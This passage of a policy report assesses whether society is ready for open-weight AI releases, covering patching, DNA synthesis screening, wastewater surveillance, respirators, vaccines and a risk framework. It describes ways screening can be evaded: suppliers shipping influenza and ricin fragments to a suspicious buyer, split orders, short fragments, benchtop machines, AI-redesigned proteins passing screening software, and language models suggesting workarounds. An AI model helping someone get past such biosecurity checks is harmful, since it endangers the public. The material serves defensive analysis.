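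Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, recommends this approach more generally. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*, she advises organizations to install fixes as fast as they can but says that "patch faster" isn't a workable answer for most of them. She would rather they reduce the number of systems an attacker can reach. Isolation also helps protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. But it requires an organization to know which machines it owns, and the ones it has forgotten are the most likely to be left exposed.

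Replacing old devices solves more of the problem but is far too slow for a release decision. If a hospital replaces its equipment every ten years, a six-month delay in release would give it time to replace only about 5%. Rewriting old software in a safer programming language also takes longer than any plausible delay.

### What exposure a readiness test could accept

No test can require every machine to have the fixes. The organizations in Qualys's data could not reach a 95% threshold, because 9% of their cases stay open indefinitely. Even 50% would have been difficult for PHP, because more than half of the services that reported a version were running an unsupported one. A certifier would have to set separate requirements for software that updates itself, supported systems that organizations manage, and machines that can't be patched.

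The strictest requirement could apply to browsers, phones and other software that updates itself. Microsoft's automatic patching service for organizations typically offers an update to 90% of a group of computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. It seems fair to ask that 90% of devices running self-updating software have fixes installed within two weeks of the fixes shipping, and that no fix for a serious flaw is visible in public code but still unshipped when the AI developer publishes the model's weights.

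For supported servers and office systems, requiring 80% to be patched is more realistic. At the pace in Qualys's data, organizations would reach that level in about seven weeks. Requiring 90% would add almost eight weeks, and by then another developer might have published an equivalent model. The certifier should check essential services separately rather than rely on a simple average, because the public would be in much more danger if the unpatched fifth were mainly hospitals and water companies than if it were restaurant websites.

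For machines that can't be patched, the useful measure is how many an attacker can reach from the internet. A certifier could require operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems to list such machines and isolate them, and could confirm part of this by scanning from outside their networks. Home routers and small businesses' old websites would mostly remain exposed. Internet providers and hosting companies could filter some of the attacks on them. A developer that waited for the owners to act would probably never release its model.

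Even the 80% figure depends on organizations treating the fixes as urgent. Qualys's figures cover flaws that criminals were already using, whereas most flaws found before a release would not have been attacked yet, so administrators might leave those updates for the next quarter. Governments could prevent this by setting deadlines. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with PHP2Shell, but only after it had evidence of attacks.

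## Screening DNA orders as a test of biological readiness

Synthesis screening means that companies that make DNA to order check what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before shipping it. Anyone can download the genetic codes of many dangerous viruses, and an AI model may help a novice understand them. But someone who wants to build a virus from its code usually depends on these companies for the DNA, which gives them a chance to refuse the order. There are far fewer of these companies than the millions of machines that software fixes have to reach.

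Concern about DNA orders grew after 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA they had bought, with no live virus to start from. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe what followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome, 78 of its roughly 185,000 letters, and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, but the story revealed that many suppliers checked orders only sometimes or not at all. In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen orders.

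### How a supplier checks an order

Software first compares the ordered DNA with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".

Under the IGSC's original protocol, a human expert then reviews the match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Many matches are false alarms because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.

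The supplier also checks the customer's name, institution and address, and looks the name up on government lists of banned buyers. US guidance lists warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job or an unusual payment method. A customer who orders a sequence of concern has to show a legitimate use for it. If doubts remain, the supplier can contact the FBI. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years. US guidance from 2010 recommended the same period, because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for illegally possessing a biological agent.

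Human review is the expensive part of screening. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but experts' time has not, so screening takes a growing share of the price. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing the experts with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more, and they withdrew the proposal within months. Suppliers can now get good screening software free from two projects, SecureDNA and IBBIS, but they still have to pay for the follow-up and sometimes turn away a sale. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor who skips screening may win that sale.

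### What US rules require

The US government first tied screening to research funding because of AI. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. From April 2025, researchers with federal life-science grants were supposed to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that declared they were following the framework. Nobody was ready to test those declarations, because NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not developed the standards and stress tests Biden had ordered by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

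In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The old text still contained a tougher standard, due on October 13, 2026. Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

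The replacement came on November 5, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, known as NSTM-6. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that campaigns for screening.) Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

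- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through a screening system that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The biggest improvement is that NIST will test screening systems and suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Operators of verified systems must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

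The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it may not take the form its drafters intended. NIST's duties depend on funding that is not guaranteed. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will come in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. A later president can also rewrite an executive policy, as the last two administrations' orders showed.

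The main gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also sell to customers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to start.

Congress could close that gap for sales in the United States. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state.

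These bills have unusual support. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Screening costs the AI companies nothing, and the manufacturers who already pay for it would like their competitors to pay too. These motives don't make the proposal worse. The lack of opposition from these industries suggests that Congress is causing the delay.

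### Rules in other countries

France already controls some longer DNA fragments from dangerous pathogens, under criminal penalties. After the rule became widely known in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools they had previously turned down even when free. This is the best evidence that a legal duty changes what suppliers do. It comes from *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, who argue for stricter law. Their work came partly from the MIT Media Lab, which launched SecureDNA.

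The UK published guidance in October 2024 for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA. Under it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the UK guidance or the US policy by making screening a legal duty regardless of who funds the research. The proposal was still under consideration in mid-2026.

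| Where | Is screening required? | Who has to do it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only for sales to federally funded researchers, fully from October 2027 | Their suppliers | NIST |
| France | In effect, for some longer fragments | Suppliers serving French researchers | French authorities, under criminal law |
| United Kingdom | No, there is only guidance | Suppliers and users are asked to | Suppliers themselves |
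| European Union | Not yet, a law is under discussion | Suppliers, including sellers of DNA-making machines | Nobody until the law takes effect |
| IGSC | By agreement among members | Members | Mostly the members themselves |

China is the largest uncertainty. Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese suppliers hold 40% of the global market, and in January 2026 they named France as the only country with controls on fragments. Some Chinese suppliers may well screen orders voluntarily, but Edison and colleagues did not include any in their audit of the industry.

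International standards could help suppliers who sell in several countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends aligning US rules with those of ISO, the international standards body. ISO can't compel anyone to follow its standards, so suppliers would be bound by them only through national law or customers' contracts. Hopkins expects access to the US market to have more effect. If foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell to Americans, many might screen all their orders, even without a treaty.

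### What happened when researchers placed test orders

Edison and colleagues ordered DNA fragments from 38 suppliers to see whether voluntary screening would stop a suspicious buyer. The fragments came from the 1918 influenza virus and from the gene for ricin, a poison. Law enforcement knew about the orders. The buyer used a pseudonym with no record of publishing in molecular biology, and the shipping address belonged to an organization without a laboratory. The researchers designed the orders so that a supplier following the US guidance of the time would detect them.

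Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped. Only one of those 36 asked for evidence that the buyer was authorized, and it did so for the ricin but not the influenza.

Several IGSC members later said that they had spotted the controlled sequences and shipped them anyway because each fragment was harmless and legal, so these numbers do not show how often the software missed something. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that US law on dangerous pathogens covers whole viral genomes but not shorter pieces. The suppliers also feared losing customers if they asked questions their competitors didn't.

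The researchers then privately told the suppliers what they had found and waited more than 90 days before publishing, following a practice from computer security. They also retested eight American suppliers outside the IGSC, several weeks after the researchers expected law enforcement to have spoken with those companies. All eight shipped influenza fragments again, and none verified the buyer or, as far as the researchers could tell, reported the order.

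The audit is a limited guide to biological readiness in 2026. It tested suppliers against the 2010 guidance, which the government has since replaced more than once, and some screening companies promised improvements afterward. The audit also describes the 1918 virus as unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related strains have left people with some immunity. But new voluntary guidance probably won't change the behavior of suppliers who ship after a warning.

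### Other gaps in coverage

Each supplier sees only its own orders, so if a buyer splits a purchase among several suppliers, each may see no reason to refuse. To catch this, suppliers would have to compare orders, but they are reluctant because the orders reveal their customers' unpublished research. Edison and colleagues recommend a shared tracking system that compares encrypted records. It would work only if most suppliers joined, including those in China.

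Screening can also miss short pieces of DNA. The NSTM-6 threshold of 50 nucleotides is much stricter than the 200 in the 2010 guidance, but Esvelt told Science that it still leaves room for someone to work with many small orders. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms, since a shorter sequence is more likely to match something by chance. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques have made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself.

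Some laboratories don't need to order DNA because they can make short pieces in a few hours with a benchtop synthesizer. Manufacturers are selling these machines more widely. DNA Script recently signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, according to The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized. Machines already in use are exempt, and the government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Like old web servers that nobody will patch, they can remain in use without the new protection. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

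AI design tools weaken the comparison on which screening depends because they can redesign a protein so that it no longer looks much like the original but may still do the same thing. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann and colleagues) reported in Science that some redesigned sequences could get past suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the team ran its tests on a computer and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the Science paper appeared.

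Coordinated disclosure worked well in that case because screening software has maintainers who can update it. It failed with the eight retested suppliers, whose problem was commercial. The fixes protect only suppliers who use the updated software, and the fixes will need replacing because the design tools keep improving. Edison and colleagues expect redesign to be a bigger problem for toxins and single proteins than for whole viruses, which stop working if too much of their genome changes.

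### Why market share misleads

Advocates and companies often describe screening coverage by market share. Suppose that suppliers with 80% of the market screen perfectly and the rest don't screen. Someone trying to buy dangerous DNA who picks a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, fails 80% of the time, but one who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen succeeds every time, even if such suppliers hold only 1% of the market.

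Even the random buyer does better than 20% if a refusal has no consequences, because he can try again. Let *s* be the share of the market that screens, and *r* the chance that a refusal leads to a report that stops him. His chance of eventually succeeding is

*P* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *s* × *r*)

| Share of market that screens | No refusal stops him | 1 in 10 does | Half do | Every refusal does | A buyer who knows an unscreened supplier |
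|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 71% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| 99% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% | 100% |

Reporting therefore matters about as much as coverage. If suppliers refuse orders but tell nobody, raising coverage from 80% to 99% only delays the random buyer. If they report refusals and each one has a 50% chance of stopping him, the same increase cuts his chance of getting the DNA from one in three to one in 50. The direct reports to the FBI under NSTM-6 may be one of its most useful parts.

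The last column falls below 100% only when no unscreened supplier is left or when the buyer can't tell which suppliers are unscreened. Monrad and colleagues want both. For the second, they propose that governments and companies maintain enough uncertainty about who screens that a criminal can't identify a weak supplier. A determined buyer would then have to choose more like one who picks suppliers at random.

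Certification makes it easier for a buyer who wants to avoid screening to guess which suppliers don't screen DNA orders. Funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so the list will be hard to keep secret, and the buyer can look for a company that isn't on it. The buyer still takes some risk, because an uncertified company may also screen. A screening law that covered every supplier would remove the problem within its territory.

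NSTM-6 could increase the screened share of the DNA market much more than it increases protection. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that federal grantees and contractors were a very large share of American DNA customers. Most big suppliers will probably want certificates to keep that business, so the screened share of the market should rise quickly. The suppliers that still don't screen would be those that serve only private buyers. Marks's version of the condition, which requires DNA companies that don't screen to start or close, is therefore a better test of protection than any percentage of the market.

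### Measuring coverage by trying to buy

Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies selling DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Counting companies is better than measuring market share, because a small careless supplier counts as much as a large careful one. But the goals would still allow almost one in five companies not to screen, and a determined buyer needs only one of them. They are reasonable milestones for the industry but would be too weak as a condition for releasing a dangerous model.

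A more direct measure is whether a red team can buy something it shouldn't be able to. The team would work with law enforcement and choose its own suppliers, mainly those that seem least careful. It would also test resellers and benchtop machines, and split some orders among companies. It would record both what arrived and who asked questions, since Edison and colleagues found that some suppliers detected a problem and shipped anyway. The details of any successful purchase should go only to those who can fix the weakness it exposed.

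The red team should have the model the developer wants to publish, with its safeguards off. Edison and colleagues warn that language models can suggest ways around screening, and Monrad and colleagues think many current procedures may be inadequate against AI agents until updated. A supplier that passed a test in 2025 may fail against a buyer with a better model. Early access would let screening companies prepare updates before the public has the weights, as with software flaws.

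If a team tests *n* randomly chosen suppliers and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 8% for 38 suppliers, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing about 300 suppliers, which may exceed the test's budget. It would be better to test every known supplier in participating countries, and to repeat the test because suppliers can change their software or staff.

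Time is the other obstacle. NSTM-6 will take full effect four years after Biden's order. Even the period from its publication to full effect is about 340 days, longer than any of the open-weight lags measured for hacking or general capability. A developer that starts this work only when its model is ready can't expect to finish before a competitor publishes an equivalent one.

A condition that required every supplier in the world to screen would amount to a ban on release for at least several years. A condition that a developer could meet would require a legal duty to screen for all suppliers in the largest markets, red-team results from each of them, and reports that reach the police. It would leave some suppliers elsewhere uncovered. The risk from this gap depends on how easily a buyer could find those suppliers and import from them. Border checks are unlikely to prevent such imports, since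 a tube of DNA is tiny and looks like any other laboratory supply.

### What complete screening would not stop

Screening only affects people who need to order DNA. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, contained bacteria that were not built from synthetic DNA. Dangerous microbes also exist in nature and in laboratory freezers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who supports screening, told Science that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

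Screening also depends on knowing which sequences are dangerous. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Suppliers have therefore relied mainly on lists of known threats. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it, but the list can't include threats that nobody has recognized.

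Trusted customers are even harder to screen. A scientist at a respected institute with a good reason to study a pathogen will pass every check, because the checks exist to let such people work. If that scientist means harm, or if someone steals from the laboratory, the supplier cannot know. A customer may also hire other companies to do the laboratory work. Sentinel Bio has started a second program on contract research firms, automated laboratories, and sellers of live pathogens, which suggests that even its staff don't expect DNA screening to be enough.

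Someone who obtains DNA through a gap in screening still has to produce an infectious virus, which takes skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Some experts have long thought this a bigger barrier than access to DNA. Edison and colleagues accept that the step from DNA to virus is harder than the steps they tested. Capable AI models could lower this barrier by helping people when an experiment goes wrong. The more they do so, the more the remaining protection depends on DNA suppliers refusing dangerous orders.

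Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened. A certifier should likewise treat screening as one of several tests it has to repeat. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether or not the pathogen was made from ordered DNA.

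## Disease detection, medical countermeasures and institutions

If someone gets past DNA screening and releases a dangerous virus, the damage depends on how soon health officials notice, how well people can avoid infection and how quickly vaccines arrive. Most of these defenses take years to build. Kevin Esvelt, who also worked on the audit of DNA suppliers, sets out a program for building them in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He argues that keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them only gains time, which governments have to use to build detection and protection. He was writing about biotechnology rather than AI models, but a readiness condition relies on much the same view of delay.

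In 2022 Esvelt thought nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He expected researchers to publish such viruses, and predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone. By his account, techniques also spread from a leading laboratory to other laboratories in about a year, to undergraduates in five years and to high school students in 12 or 13.

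He proposed delaying misuse through a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses, insurance against catastrophic accidents, and universal DNA screening. Governments would detect outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in sewage and air filters at travel hubs. They would defend against outbreaks by giving essential workers better respirators and cleaning indoor air with germicidal light.

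### How much AI helps novices in the laboratory

An AI model that taught beginners well would shorten those 12 or 13 years. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

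So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Those models are therefore unlikely to have increased a novice's chances fivefold, but they may have doubled them.

AI helps more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. Those models are newer than the ones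 the novices used, but the gap suggests that novices don't get all the help a model could give them.

A common explanation for the laboratory result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that wrong advice from the models also contributed. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having planned correctly. Only 29 of them used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The reanalysis did not test new beginners in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how many more would succeed with better advice.

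Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Both articles come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded. SecureBio builds detection systems, so it has some interest in the conclusion. But the trial's results give little reason to expect the barrier to last.

Better evidence will probably come late. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, a delay about as long as the lag between hosted models and open-weight ones. A co-author wrote for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, that studies like this often don't fit into commercial release schedules. Forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* said they would associate a fivefold effect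 in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Governments that wait for such a result before building defenses will start too late.

### Finding outbreaks in wastewater

The CDC, the US public health agency, launched a national system for testing wastewater in September 2020. By January 2026 it covered more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. The system tests for particular diseases, such as influenza and mpox. In Oregon, sewage contained measles about 10 weeks before anyone reported a case, but researchers discovered this only later, from stored samples. Officials in Mesa County, Colorado, got a warning early enough to use, about a week before a doctor confirmed the first two cases.

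Targeted tests can also miss a variant of the disease they look for. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes a type of measles that caused 5% to 10% of US cases in 2025 and that the wastewater test missed. Public health officials later released an improved procedure because they knew what to look for. With an engineered virus, they might not.

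Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. Esvelt proposes having computers search the resulting data for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common or turns up in several places at once. The method has been slow and expensive, though the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that costs have fallen.

CASPER, the US network for metagenomic wastewater sequencing, is still small. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites over two years, an average of fewer than two samples per site each month. By comparison, Esvelt recommended daily sampling at major air hubs. Even so, SecureBio reports that CASPER has produced most of the metagenomic wastewater data in the main public archive.

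Esvelt estimated that the United States could sequence wastewater from all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system at air hubs might cost only tens of millions. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes work with the CDC on sewage from aircraft. In its 2027 budget documents, the CDC requests support for Biothreat Radar, which would include sequencing at ports of entry. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the country could transform its pathogen detection within two to three years.

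The older system has had trouble keeping its funding. In January 2026 the administration was proposing to cut it from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that a February appropriations law seemed to secure the funding, but the law covered only the fiscal year ending in September. In April, NEHA, an association of environmental health workers, warned that the CDC would have no money to sustain the national program after September 30. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, joined others in asking Congress for at least $120 million for the next year. A bill from two senators, the PREDICT Act, would expand the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

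Running the US wastewater surveillance system costs about 37 cents per resident each year. In *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S*, Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite their estimate that it could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. Even if that estimate is far too high, the system would still be worth its cost. This matters because the Brown University Pandemic Center finds that few studies have rigorously examined cost-effectiveness.

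Officials also have to know how to respond to an alarm. The Center for Health Security imagines a system that finds an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the sewage of three large cities, with a genetic sequence that differs from known influenza by 15%. Officials would have to decide whether to wait for a patient, warn hospitals or tell the public. The center wants governments to write rules for such decisions and train staff while they build the technology. Writing the rules takes much less time than building the network, so delaying a model's release by a few months could give governments enough time to write them.

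### Respirators and cleaner air

Esvelt wanted a respirator that essential workers would trust and wear all day during a very deadly pandemic. It would blow filtered air into a mask, work even if the wearer put it on badly, and be safe to take off. Powered respirators already filter well. He estimated that one in perfect condition would cut a worst-case exposure to a virus like measles from as many as 10,000 infectious units to between one and six. They mainly lacked comfort and ease of safe use, and he thought adding these wouldn't require any fundamental advance.

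Esvelt counted food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing as essential, which together employ about 10% of Americans. He estimated that stockpiling enough of the new respirators for one-seventh of the population, and arranging delivery, would cost less than $300 per person. For the United States, the total would be about $15 billion if he meant per worker and $100 billion if he meant per resident, which his wording leaves unclear. He gave no date for finishing the respirator's design, but governments could still buy existing respirators, list the workers who need them and practice delivering them.

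Germicidal light doesn't require people to do anything. Light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometers kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. The studies Esvelt reviewed suggested it was safe, but there were few of them, and the two main bodies that set exposure limits disagreed by a factor of about 20. Nobody had measured how much the lamps reduced infection in human populations. He proposed installing them at many sites, turning on half at random and testing the occupants over a year.

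In 2022 the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, or $200,000 to $400,000 for a school of 2,000 square meters. Esvelt hoped that employers would pay because infectious disease cost them about $2,000 per worker each year. But if each worker takes up 15 square meters, the lamps would cost $1,500 to $3,000 per worker a year, so they would have to prevent most illness to pay for themselves. Widespread use probably depends on cheaper light sources. Esvelt wrote that LEDs would have to become at least fifty times as efficient to compete. He also expected that the 2022 lamps alone could not contain a virus as contagious as measles, because people also infect each other at close range while talking.

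### Vaccines within 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research and development fell again in the 2024 fiscal year, and funding for treatments fell the most.

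In 2025 the US government closed Project NextGen and a group of research centers looking for antiviral drugs. Other work continued, including vaccine research on mpox, Marburg, Nipah and pandemic influenza. A new coalition to develop treatments was due to launch in 2026 with projects on two virus families, but had little initial funding. The secretariat that tracks this work will close in March 2027.

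Esvelt's objection is that 100 days would be too slow even if the mission succeeded. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer. Within 100 days of its sequencing in South Africa, the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. If the number of infections doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days one infection has become

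*N* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

One infection becomes more than 33 million in 100 days if cases double every four days and nothing slows the spread, but about 1,000 if they double every ten days. Respirators, cleaner air and early warnings could slow the virus enough for a 100-day vaccine to be useful. Vaccines would still not cover every threat. Scientists have never managed to make one for HIV, and Esvelt warned that someone could design a virus to evade known vaccines and drugs.

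### Staff, budgets and recovery

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes resilience as the capacity of institutions to identify risks, choose responses and carry them out at the necessary scale. It gives the example of road safety, where complaints about unsafe cars peaked in 1965 and deaths began to fall around 1970, after years of changes to cars, laws and habits.

The measles outbreaks give some idea of how much work a response takes, even for a disease that doctors already know how to recognize and prevent. In Colorado, health officials traced 225 contacts of the first two patients and found five more cases. At that rate, officials would have to trace more than 110,000 contacts for 1,000 patients. In Oregon, officials took 15 weeks to stop an outbreak of 30 cases, though the community involved did not readily seek medical care.

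Budgets for this work are unstable. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration proposed $4.3 billion for the CDC and Congress gave it $9.1 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. The request for 2027 was about $5.5 billion, though the Congressional Research Service notes that it would move some programs to other agencies. NACCHO, which represents local health departments, reports that the 2027 request would also end the Hospital Preparedness Program and the Medical Reserve Corps, and cut about $62 million from the national stockpile of medical supplies.

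Congress may reject these cuts as well. But the administration can also withdraw money it has already awarded. In February 2026 it planned to take back about $600 million from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota, as HealthDay's *Trump Pulls $600M in Public Health Funds From Four States* (2026) reported. Some of those grants paid for staff, data systems and outbreak response. A health department can't easily hire and train people with money it may lose within the year.

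Budgets are a weaker guide to recovery from cyberattacks. The PHP emergency of October 2026 hardly tested recovery, because few organizations had a confirmed break-in. To estimate its recovery time, a hospital or water company would have to rehearse an attack by shutting down its main systems, working without them and restoring them from backups. Until the main operators have done this, nobody can say whether six months would be enough to prepare them. In pandemic response, too, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says the systems for rapid activation remain "under-tested".

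### What fits into a few months

AISI estimated the open-weight lag at four to seven months for hacking, but the lag for help with laboratory work could be shorter or longer. The table is based on an assumed lag of about six months. Its second column is a rough judgment of what a well-funded government could do in that time.

| Defense | Could finish in six months | Could only start | Time to complete |
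|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater tests for known diseases | Securing the existing sites' funding | Covering the rest of the population | Unknown, depends on annual budgets |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Rules for acting on an alarm, more frequent sampling | A national network | Two to three years, by IFP's estimate |
| Respirators | Lists of essential workers, purchases of existing models | A better design and a full stockpile | Unknown |
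| Germicidal light | Plans for safety studies and trials | Testing and wide installation | Unknown, but more than a year |
| Vaccines in 100 days | Plans for emergency clinical trials | Drug development, factories, regulation | Unknown, the target is still out of reach |
| Health departments and hospitals | An exercise, emergency grants | Hiring and training | Unknown, probably years |
| Recovery from cyberattacks | A first rehearsal at major operators | Repairing what it reveals | Unknown until rehearsals |

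None of the seven defenses could be finished within the buffer, and only metagenomic sequencing has a published estimate of how long it would take. More money would speed up most of them, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow people for a year. If a readiness condition required finished defenses, a developer would have to wait years to release a model.

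## Deciding what counts as ready and who certifies it

Developers can meet a readiness condition only if it accepts some unfinished defenses, so someone must decide how much defense is enough. In 2023, Marks left the certifier's name blank. Researchers and developers have since described what a certifier should weigh, but they have written little about how to measure it.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

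*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to include society's defenses in a release decision. It proposes judging each model on four dimensions. Five of its eight contributors work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and three work at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose rules. Published weights can end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project in any country.
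- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users to groups with as much money and computing power as a developer. They can also help each other, because a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.
- **Enabling capability** is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further. What the model does on the day of release matters less.
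- **Societal resilience** is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover. The examples include AI-assisted detection of cyberattacks, mandatory checks on DNA orders and teaching people to recognize misinformation.

The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. The framework contains no formula, but the idea can be written as

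*X*(*E*, *T*, *C*) ≤ *R*

where *X* is the exposure from the first three dimensions and *R* is resilience. A developer may publish while the inequality holds. This is a version of the capability threshold that rises as defenses improve.

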